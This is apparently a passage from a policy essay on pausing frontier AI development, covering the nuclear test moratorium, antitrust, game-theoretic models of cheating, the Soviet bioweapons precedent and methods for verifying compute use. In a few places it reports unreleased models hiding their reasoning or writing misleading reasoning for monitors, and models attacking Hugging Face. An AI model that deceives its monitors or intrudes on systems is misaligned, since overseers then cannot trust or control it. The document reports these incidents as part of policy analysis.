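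Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company gives up in a pause of this kind. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one generation of models and was going to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake pause. Amodei writes that the company now works with embedded evaluators, who could settle the question if Anthropic lets them see its original schedule. Investors did not seem to mind the pause, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

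Each company acted without waiting for its rivals, so it could move immediately but can also reverse its decision whenever it likes. Quartz reported that Anthropic itself had said in June that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It also noted that the company had already withdrawn an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

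### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a pause in nuclear testing that lasted nearly three years, with no treaty and no inspectors. The three countries had opened talks in Geneva on a test ban on 31 October, and President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November before it stopped.

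The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on very little about their pause in nuclear testing. The Geneva talks kept getting stuck on how many inspections each side would allow, since nobody could reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing and would only give notice before it did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb two months later. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would. They did not consider these to be tests, and no written agreement defined what counted as one.

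In July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that they would resume testing in the autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

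The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium openly, not through secret explosions, but it had prepared in secret and so gained several months on the United States. When the American military later accepted the 1963 treaty, which banned all tests except those underground, it insisted on staying ready to resume the banned tests. A country in an AI pause would have the same motive to keep its chips running and its research teams together. A rival could not easily tell from these preparations whether the country planned to leave the agreement or only feared that another country would.

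The moratorium kept the air free of new American, British and Soviet fallout for almost three years, and the talks that began with it eventually led to the treaty. An informal pause can therefore give negotiators time. But a large nuclear test in the atmosphere can be detected from far away, and an AI training run can't, so an unverified AI pause would probably be more fragile. Even a duty to give six months' notice before restarting tests would have removed much of the Soviet advantage, if the other side could have trusted it.

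### Arguments for and against a pause

The main argument for a pause is the size of the possible loss. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry is allowed to run a risk close to that. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, because he thinks careful developers can make it very small. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

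The most common argument against a pause is that rivals would continue development. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when the most careful company builds it, and 60% when another company does, the most careful company makes the world less safe by stopping alone. This reasoning holds for a company stopping alone, but every company can believe that it is the most careful one. It is also not an argument against a pause that covers all companies.

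A country faces a similar calculation but has more leeway. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months in the summer of 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they race ahead with weak security, China may steal the models they build, so a pause spent on security could even lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other means of slowing China down, and supports three bills on chip exports and chip security. These points make a fairly good case for an American pause of some months, but not for the decades that MIRI has in mind, which would require China to stop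 as well.

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit on compute less effective. At MIRI's rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, a training run at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2025 frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years. At the rates Bengio and colleagues give, this would take two and a half to six and a half years. Governments can lower the limit each year, though it would eventually cover ordinary computers. They can also restrict research, or measure what models can do instead of the compute used to train them. Measuring capabilities would stay effective the longest, but inspectors would have to examine models that their owners want to keep secret, and they could only test a dangerous model after it exists.

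Chips would also accumulate during a pause. If developers kept buying more and faster chips for five years at the rates in Epoch AI's trend data, the first training run after the pause could have about 75 times the computing power of the last one before it. In practice they would buy fewer because they would have less use for them, but they would still need more chips to run existing models for customers. The AI Futures Project calls such a stockpile "dry tinder" because it could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to keep either side from racing ahead with its stockpile. Scher and colleagues consider getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to restart AI development, but everybody would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose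 to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, and they concede that this may not be the best balance.

A long pause would also delay real benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Supporters reply that today's models would remain available and that research on narrow medical AI could continue. MIRI would have to make the exemption for that research broad, because ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is just above the treaty's ceiling. Plan A would delay much less of this progress, since it lets general models improve too.

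Some people fear the enforcement of a pause more than the technology. Governments would track chips and monitor training and researchers, and an authoritarian government might misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is near. Someone who doubts this will think a pause accepts a certain loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one.

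A pause could also entrench the companies that are ahead. Under the MIRI treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models trained with perhaps a hundred times more compute than any newcomer could legally use, while saving the cost of training new ones. Plan A reduces this advantage by making research public, and a rule that companies spend most of their compute on customers would at least increase supply and lower prices. A government could also require the leaders to license their models to competitors. MIRI's treaty does little about the problem, although the proposal predicts heavy costs for the industry as a whole.

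### The antitrust dispute

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four AI companies publicly backed a slowdown, subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the subscribers' claim that this public support was an unlawful agreement among competitors. American law has prohibited agreements that restrain trade since 1890, so customers would have grounds to complain if competitors, such as carmakers, agreed to stop improving their products.

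The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. Companies that merely do the same thing at the same time do not break the law. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would benefit them. Much of what the four chief executives said in September was such a request. OpenAI and Anthropic then each delayed training on its own initiative, which any company may do.

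A pause that the companies agreed among themselves would be much more vulnerable under antitrust law, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that people who thought it unsafe in their own industry should ask Congress to change the law.

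Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can describe an escaped agent or share a testing method with little legal risk, but they take a far greater legal risk if they agree on how fast to develop their products.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter an ordinary cartel, and the companies asking for it would gain from less competition. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, as the September suit shows. Even if the Justice Department tells companies in advance that it has no plans to challenge an arrangement, private plaintiffs such as chatbot subscribers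 can still sue for three times their losses.

Existing US law offers a possible basis for companies to coordinate a pause. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, and those that keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials attend the meetings, so the companies cannot secretly discuss prices there. However, the law is meant to increase production, so a court might find that it does not cover an AI slowdown.

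Companies would not be conspiring with one another if a law or treaty ordered them all to pause, but the Trump administration has shown no wish to give such an order. The day after the White House announced its incident channel with China, Condon reported that the president had answered calls for a slowdown by saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

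## Why a government or company might continue in secret

Trump publicly refused to slow AI development, so the Chinese government knows his position. A government could instead join a pause and secretly continue its work. How tempting this is depends on what the government hopes to gain, how likely it thinks the others are to notice, and how dangerous it believes its own project is.

### A simple model of cheating

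Suppose a government has joined a pause and is considering covert development, which is AI work that breaks the agreement and that the government hides from the other parties. If it cares only about its own interests, it will cheat when

(1 − q)V − qC − rL > S

Here q is the chance that others catch the government or company in time, V is the value of the lead it gains if they don't, and C is the penalty it faces if they do. The variable r is the added chance that its own project causes a catastrophe, L is its loss in that catastrophe, and S is the value of keeping the agreement.

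This example uses V = 100, C = 60, L = 500 and S = 20. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the government thinks its project adds a 5% risk of catastrophe, it subtracts 25, and cheating is worthwhile as long as q is below about 34%. If it puts the risk at 15%, it subtracts 75, and cheating is worthwhile only if q is below about 3%. If it puts the risk at 16% or more, cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody will ever find out.

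An incident that raises the perceived risk r can therefore deter cheating as much as a large force of inspectors can. If the risk is 5%, inspectors need about a 34% chance of catching a cheat to deter it, but if the risk is 15%, they need only about a 3% chance. Doubling the penalty at 5% risk only lowers the required chance from 34% to 25%.

But the incident raises r only if it changes the government's opinion of its own project. Officials who conclude that OpenAI was careless and that their own engineers are not will leave r unchanged. The incident may also raise V, because an agent that can break into a well-defended company is useful as well as alarming. If r rises to 15% but the lead now looks worth 200, cheating is worthwhile whenever q is below 40%, which makes it more attractive than it was before the incident.

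Fear of a cheating rival lowers S. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and would lose 100 if the rival secretly got ahead. Suppose it also believes that a secret project of its own would prevent that loss. Keeping the agreement is then worth 20 − 50 = −30. Even with r at 15%, the break-even point returns to 34%, so the suspicion cancels the whole effect of the incident.

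| What the government believes | Cheating pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| Its project adds a 5% risk of catastrophe | 34% |
| The same, but the penalty is twice as large | 25% |
| Its project adds a 15% risk | 3% |
| 15% risk, but the lead is worth twice as much | 40% |
| 15% risk, and even odds that the rival is cheating | 34% |

The formula counts the full risk of catastrophe even when inspectors stop the project early. If only undetected projects are dangerous, the first and third rows become 41% and 6%, which barely changes the conclusion. It matters more that the formula has no timescale. Whether others catch a cheat "in time" depends on its breakout time, which is how long it needs to gain a decisive result after it starts cheating, and AI that speeds up AI research would shorten that time. The formula also treats cheating as a single yes-or-no decision, but a real government could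 start with a small research group that it could later close or deny.

Nobody knows the true value of r, so governments will have to guess, and the one with the lowest guess has the most reason to cheat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem. When several actors could each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them determines the outcome. An incident may therefore convince most governments but not the least cautious one. The formula also treats a government as if it had a single set of interests, and it leaves out any reluctance to break promises.

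### Would each side stop if the other did?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would rather stop together than race together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the idea to both companies and countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formula for countries in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability down, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and both countries end up doing as little safety work as they can. However, the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, and this omission makes the result almost inevitable.

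Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a country which believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race to bring war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Each side would then prefer to stop if the other did. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after the hare.

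*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives illustrative payoffs for two countries that must each choose whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets something between 0 and 3. Assuming that payoff is 1, a country should stop if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will stop too. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad the country thinks losing would be. If losing the race counts as −10 instead of 0, the country needs to be about 85% sure that its rival will stop.

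Some officials probably consider falling behind in AI worse than running a serious risk of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

The two games call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would cheat even if it were certain its rival was honest, so inspectors and penalties have to deter it. In a trust dilemma, an honest government mainly needs inspectors to assure it that the other side has stopped. Inspections can also reduce what a cheat stands to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a well-checked agreement makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead,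 so inspections lower V as well as raising q.

Whether a country has reason to cheat depends largely on how dangerous it thinks AI is. In the cheating model, nobody would cheat on an honest partner once r is above 16%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar threshold. In each round of its game, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn only 1 each, so without any further risk both do better by being unsafe. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, both would do better by being safe, although the unsafe choice still earns more points in each round. Falling behind drove players to unsafe choices,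 and a country that believes its rival is ahead may respond in the same way.

Other recent models add variables that can make restraint serve a country's own interests. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states weigh the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and their own uncertainty before they choose to race or pause. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These models can show that a pause might be in a country's interest, but not whether its leaders believe the numbers. A president who puts the risk at 1% will weigh racing against pausing differently from one who puts it at 30%, and neither may know the other's estimate.

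### What happens to safety in a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

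A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that slightly reduces its safety becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity is high, but it also makes its own victory more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with a larger µ, because capability then matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

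The following chances of disaster come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2, meaning the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

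In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", an AI race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, meaning how much each would mind a rival winning. A neck-and-neck race is therefore nearly certain to end in disaster. Amodei's statement that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead follows the same logic.

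The table does not justify countries keeping their AI projects secret from each other. In the safest column, teams don't know their own capability. That assumption seemed reasonable in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was, but leading companies now measure their models constantly. A country that hides its project also leaves its rival to guess how capable it is, and a frightened rival may guess too high. When skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, the order of the last two columns can reverse. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% if two teams know everything and 56% if each knows only its own capability.

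This model also leaves out agreements and inspections, and its teams can choose how careful to be but not whether to stop. Even so, its result suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they report. Reporting that a rival has stopped training is reassuring, but reporting that it is three weeks behind may start a race.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a great power secretly breaking an arms treaty it had helped to write. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since 1928. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its own programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United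 States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* notes that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

At the end of 1971, before any country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. Soviet leaders had therefore decided to cheat before they signed, rather than later when the treaty became inconvenient.

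Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 and presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, it had some forty sites, and its staff divided their time about equally between new weapons and cures. The medical work made the cover story believable. Scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat, and the programme became by far the largest of its kind in the world.

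Western governments suspected a violation, particularly after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia has since gone back to denying it.

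Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain why the Soviet leadership continued its biological weapons program in secret. The reasons were partly military. Soviet generals thought the United States was ahead in the nuclear balance, and germs could have killed Americans who survived a nuclear war. Several scientists believed that the main target was China, with its enormous army. The armed forces also liked to copy any new Western technology, and genetic engineering was the newest.

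Other reasons had little to do with war. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate. Some colleagues of General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, thought germ weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. A revolution in biology gave him a good argument against that view.

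Distrust was another reason the Soviet Union continued its germ weapons programme in secret. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still making germ weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit had been superficial. American intelligence had added to the distrust in the late 1960s by planting false stories that suggested the United States had a hidden programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

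But the distrust may have been partly an excuse. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but they had no reason to tell people whose budgets depended on the threat. Any account of the leadership's motives is partly guesswork, because the official papers are still secret and the scientists who have talked did not have the clearance to know how the leadership decided.

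In terms of the cheating model, q was very low because the treaty had no inspectors, a vaccine plant can hide a weapons laboratory, and the Soviet Union classified the programme even more highly than its nuclear one. The gain, V, looked large to the people who proposed the programme but turned out to be small, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone and the Soviet Union could not reveal the weapons without revealing that it had broken the treaty.

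A secret AI model would be more useful than a secret biological weapon, because a government could use the model every day to break into computers, design weapons or improve the next model without revealing that it exists. Some researchers also have a motive to support secret work. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted biological weapons partly to win funding for molecular biology, and AI has at least as many researchers who want more chips and know that mentioning China or America will help to get them.

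### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can hold back its best AI without breaking any agreement. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the internal debates. Some wanted future frontier models to stay inside the companies, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the problems were fixable. One worry was that the strongest models had begun to hide their reasoning or to write misleading versions of it for the people who monitor them.

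OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased.

One such model, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, was already public knowledge. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an Anthropic risk report that mentioned it. Staff used the model heavily for coding, agents and producing data, and Anthropic had no plans to sell it. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release, so Model 2 was not necessarily a change of strategy. But Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

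Companies have commercial reasons to keep a strong model to themselves. Customers with access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation, so a developer keeps the whole benefit only by reserving the model for its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI research itself, gives an advantage too valuable to forgo. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies might gradually release less for this reason. But OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, and investors like to see products.

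A model can be more dangerous when used inside a company than when sold. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that an internal model may have access to the company's training systems, security controls and model weights, and that staff sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters. Outsiders can't test these internal models. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that policymakers still lack the information to judge those risks.

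Developing and using AI models internally is not covert development today, because no agreement forbids it, but it could become so under a pause. If a treaty restricted only the release of models, companies could comply while continuing to develop them internally, and from outside this would look the same as stopping. A treaty that restricted training would also prohibit training new models for internal use. If it restricted AI research as well, it would have to limit what staff do with existing models.

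Companies also have less to lose than countries in a catastrophe. A company's losses are limited by bankruptcy, however much damage it does, so for a purely selfish company L may be closer to 100 than to 500. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 47% when r is 5%, or below 41% when r is 15%. An incident that would persuade a government to stop would barely affect such a company's decision. Real executives have families and consciences, and several have asked for limits. But Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, told colleagues and the public that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The same fear lowers S for a government, and it can affect people who take the danger entirely seriously.

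### Secrecy that safety requires

Some secrecy makes AI safer. Developers have to guard the weights of a powerful model, and anyone who finds an unknown software flaw should keep it secret until it is patched. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) also reports that the company planned to release the rest of the model broadly. OpenAI told the public what it was withholding and why.

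A government that is cheating has to hide that a project exists, which legitimate secrecy usually doesn't require. A government can tell the other parties that it runs a military data centre, and perhaps let inspectors confirm that nobody is training a frontier model there, without revealing what else the computers do. Refusing every check is more suspicious, but it doesn't prove cheating, because every intelligence agency has computers that it would never show to foreigners, even if it had joined a pause in good faith.

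A government or company that wanted to break an agreement could hide an AI project by citing national security, which officials accept as a reason not to ask questions. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, hid in a similar way by posing as civilian medical research. An agreement that exempted military systems would be easier to sign, but each party would have to wonder what the others were building under the exemption.

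### Why many parties might stay honest

A secret project is a poor place to do research because its leaders can't advertise jobs, its scientists can't publish, and outsiders can't point out their mistakes. The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since it gathered many of the world's best physicists and built an atomic bomb in about three years. But it did so during a world war, and Soviet spies still worked inside it. Today's AI researchers can earn fortunes working openly, and many of them fear the system that a secret project would try to build. They also talk to outsiders. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies are known for guarding their research.

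Chips are another constraint. A government that moves a large share of its chips into a hidden project takes them from companies and customers who will notice, and a small hidden cluster could need years for a training run that a frontier company finishes in months. That delay matters less during a pause, because if everyone else really has stopped, even a slow project will eventually pass them.

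A secret project also has no outsiders to catch its mistakes. In 2026, outsiders caught the Hugging Face intrusion and made the wiki posts public. A secret project could also hardly ask for help if its model escaped. Secrecy therefore raises r. A government that took this into account would find cheating less attractive than it appears in the basic calculation, but the project's supporters are unlikely to mention this in their proposal.

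The rival may also not be cheating. Judging by China's public words and behaviour, Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing towards superintelligence. They note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are mostly missing, and that much of the talk about a race comes from American companies with an interest in it. They also cite the US government's willingness to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing either, but the tighter export controls of November 2026 have weakened that evidence. Public behaviour is also a limited guide to secret projects, as the Soviet example shows. Still, a government that starts a secret project because it assumes its rival is cheating would give that rival a good reason to start one too.

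Countries keep many of their agreements. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a handful, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, are known to have secretly worked on a bomb while they were members. Most of the others never wanted one, or decided they were safer if their neighbours had none either, which is how a trust dilemma should turn out.

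These examples probably make countries look more honest than they are, since successful cheating looks like compliance. In 1985 a list of treaties that the Soviet Union had kept might well have included the one on biological weapons, which it was secretly violating. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom also argued that compliance is often high because governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway. A duty to report escaped agents is close to such a promise. A long pause on frontier AI would require governments to give up something that many of them badly want, so their good record with easier treaties is only weak evidence that they would comply with a pause.

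## Checking compliance at declared data centres and laboratories

Before pausing AI development, a government will want to verify that its rival is pausing too. Most proposals start with declared facilities, the data centres and laboratories that a country reports and opens to checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), breaks the task into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Were the same chips used for anything else? And does the country have undeclared chips?

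Answering the last question requires searching for hidden sites and smuggled chips, which inspections of declared facilities can't replace. A cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so the overall chance of catching it (q in the cheating model) is roughly the chance of catching it on that question.

| Check | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
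| Count and seal chips | The declared chips are there and have stayed there | Entry to the data centre, cameras | Almost at once |
| Record workloads | What the operator says each chip did, in a form it can't change later | Logs, or devices on the network cables | Ordinary logs exist; secure recording needs development |
| Re-run a random sample | The recorded work really happened | Code, data and weights, inside a facility both sides trust | Basic methods exist, the facility does not |
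| Measure power or current | Whether the chips do extra work | Sensors beside the chips | Laboratory tests |
| Limit data links | Separate groups of chips are not training one large model | Entry and control of the cabling, but no code | Probably soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Add tamper-resistant hardware | The chips ran only permitted work | New devices in the servers, or new chips | Months to years for devices, longer for chips |
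| Interview staff | Whether employees know of a violation | Private contact with employees | At once, but nobody knows how reliable it is |

### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the AI chips, note their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. They could put seals on the server racks that visibly break if opened, and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research estimates that this could begin almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues would also track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They suggest copying the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes.

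The cameras may be hard to get. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that nobody sells the tamper-proof kind that the IAEA uses, and proposes an ordinary security camera as a substitute.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could send the replies from another machine.

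Counting chips shows inspectors where the chips are, but not what they are being used for, unless they are switched off. The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore require a country to power down any chips whose use inspectors can't establish, and to let inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This rule is crude, but it gives the owner a strong reason to help inspectors find a better method.

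### Recording the work

Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can work out how many hours of computing it can do. If the operator accounts for nearly all of those hours, few are left for a secret project. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator logs every job, recording which chips ran it, when, and with what code and data.

Few operators would let a rival country read such a log. They could instead hand over each record's hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, but even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. If inspectors later ask about a job, the operator has to produce data that match the hash it gave them at the time, so it can't invent an innocent history after seeing which jobs they chose.

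The operator could still leave a job out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording the traffic on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. A device on the cables hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors. Simple optical splitters let the operator monitor the link to the inspectors and confirm that it carries nothing else. A secret job could still run inside the building, but the operator would struggle to get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The design assumes that somebody guards the building against extra cables and hidden transmitters.

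Inspectors will never verify every hour, because jobs crash and some records turn out to be unusable. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors verify 95% of the chip-hours over 30 days:

10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 7,200,000 chip-hours

5% of 7,200,000 = 360,000 unverified chip-hours

360,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

The speed in the last line is that of an H100 running at 40% of capacity. The hidden computation could equal about 1/200 of a 2025 frontier training run. That would be half the MIRI treaty's limit for any training run, but 50 times the threshold above which the treaty requires approval. To keep hidden computation below that threshold, inspectors would have to verify 99.9% of the chip-hours.

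For a whole country, verifying 95% of computation is far too little. With a million chips, the unverified 5% would come to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough for a 2025 frontier training run every two months. This is an upper limit, because a cheat would have trouble combining scattered hours from many data centres into one run. Still, negotiators would do better to set a limit on unverified computation in FLOP than as a percentage.

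### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check whether a training record is true by repeating part of the work. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a particular moment. Inspectors would load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data up to the point where the next checkpoint was saved, and compare the resulting weights with that checkpoint.

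Checks that require a model's weights have to happen in a facility that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, without either seeing the other's data. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting country supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. The inspected country could block radio signals and search departing staff for storage devices. No such facility exists yet.

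Inspectors draw the sample at random. If a share p of the records is false and they check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

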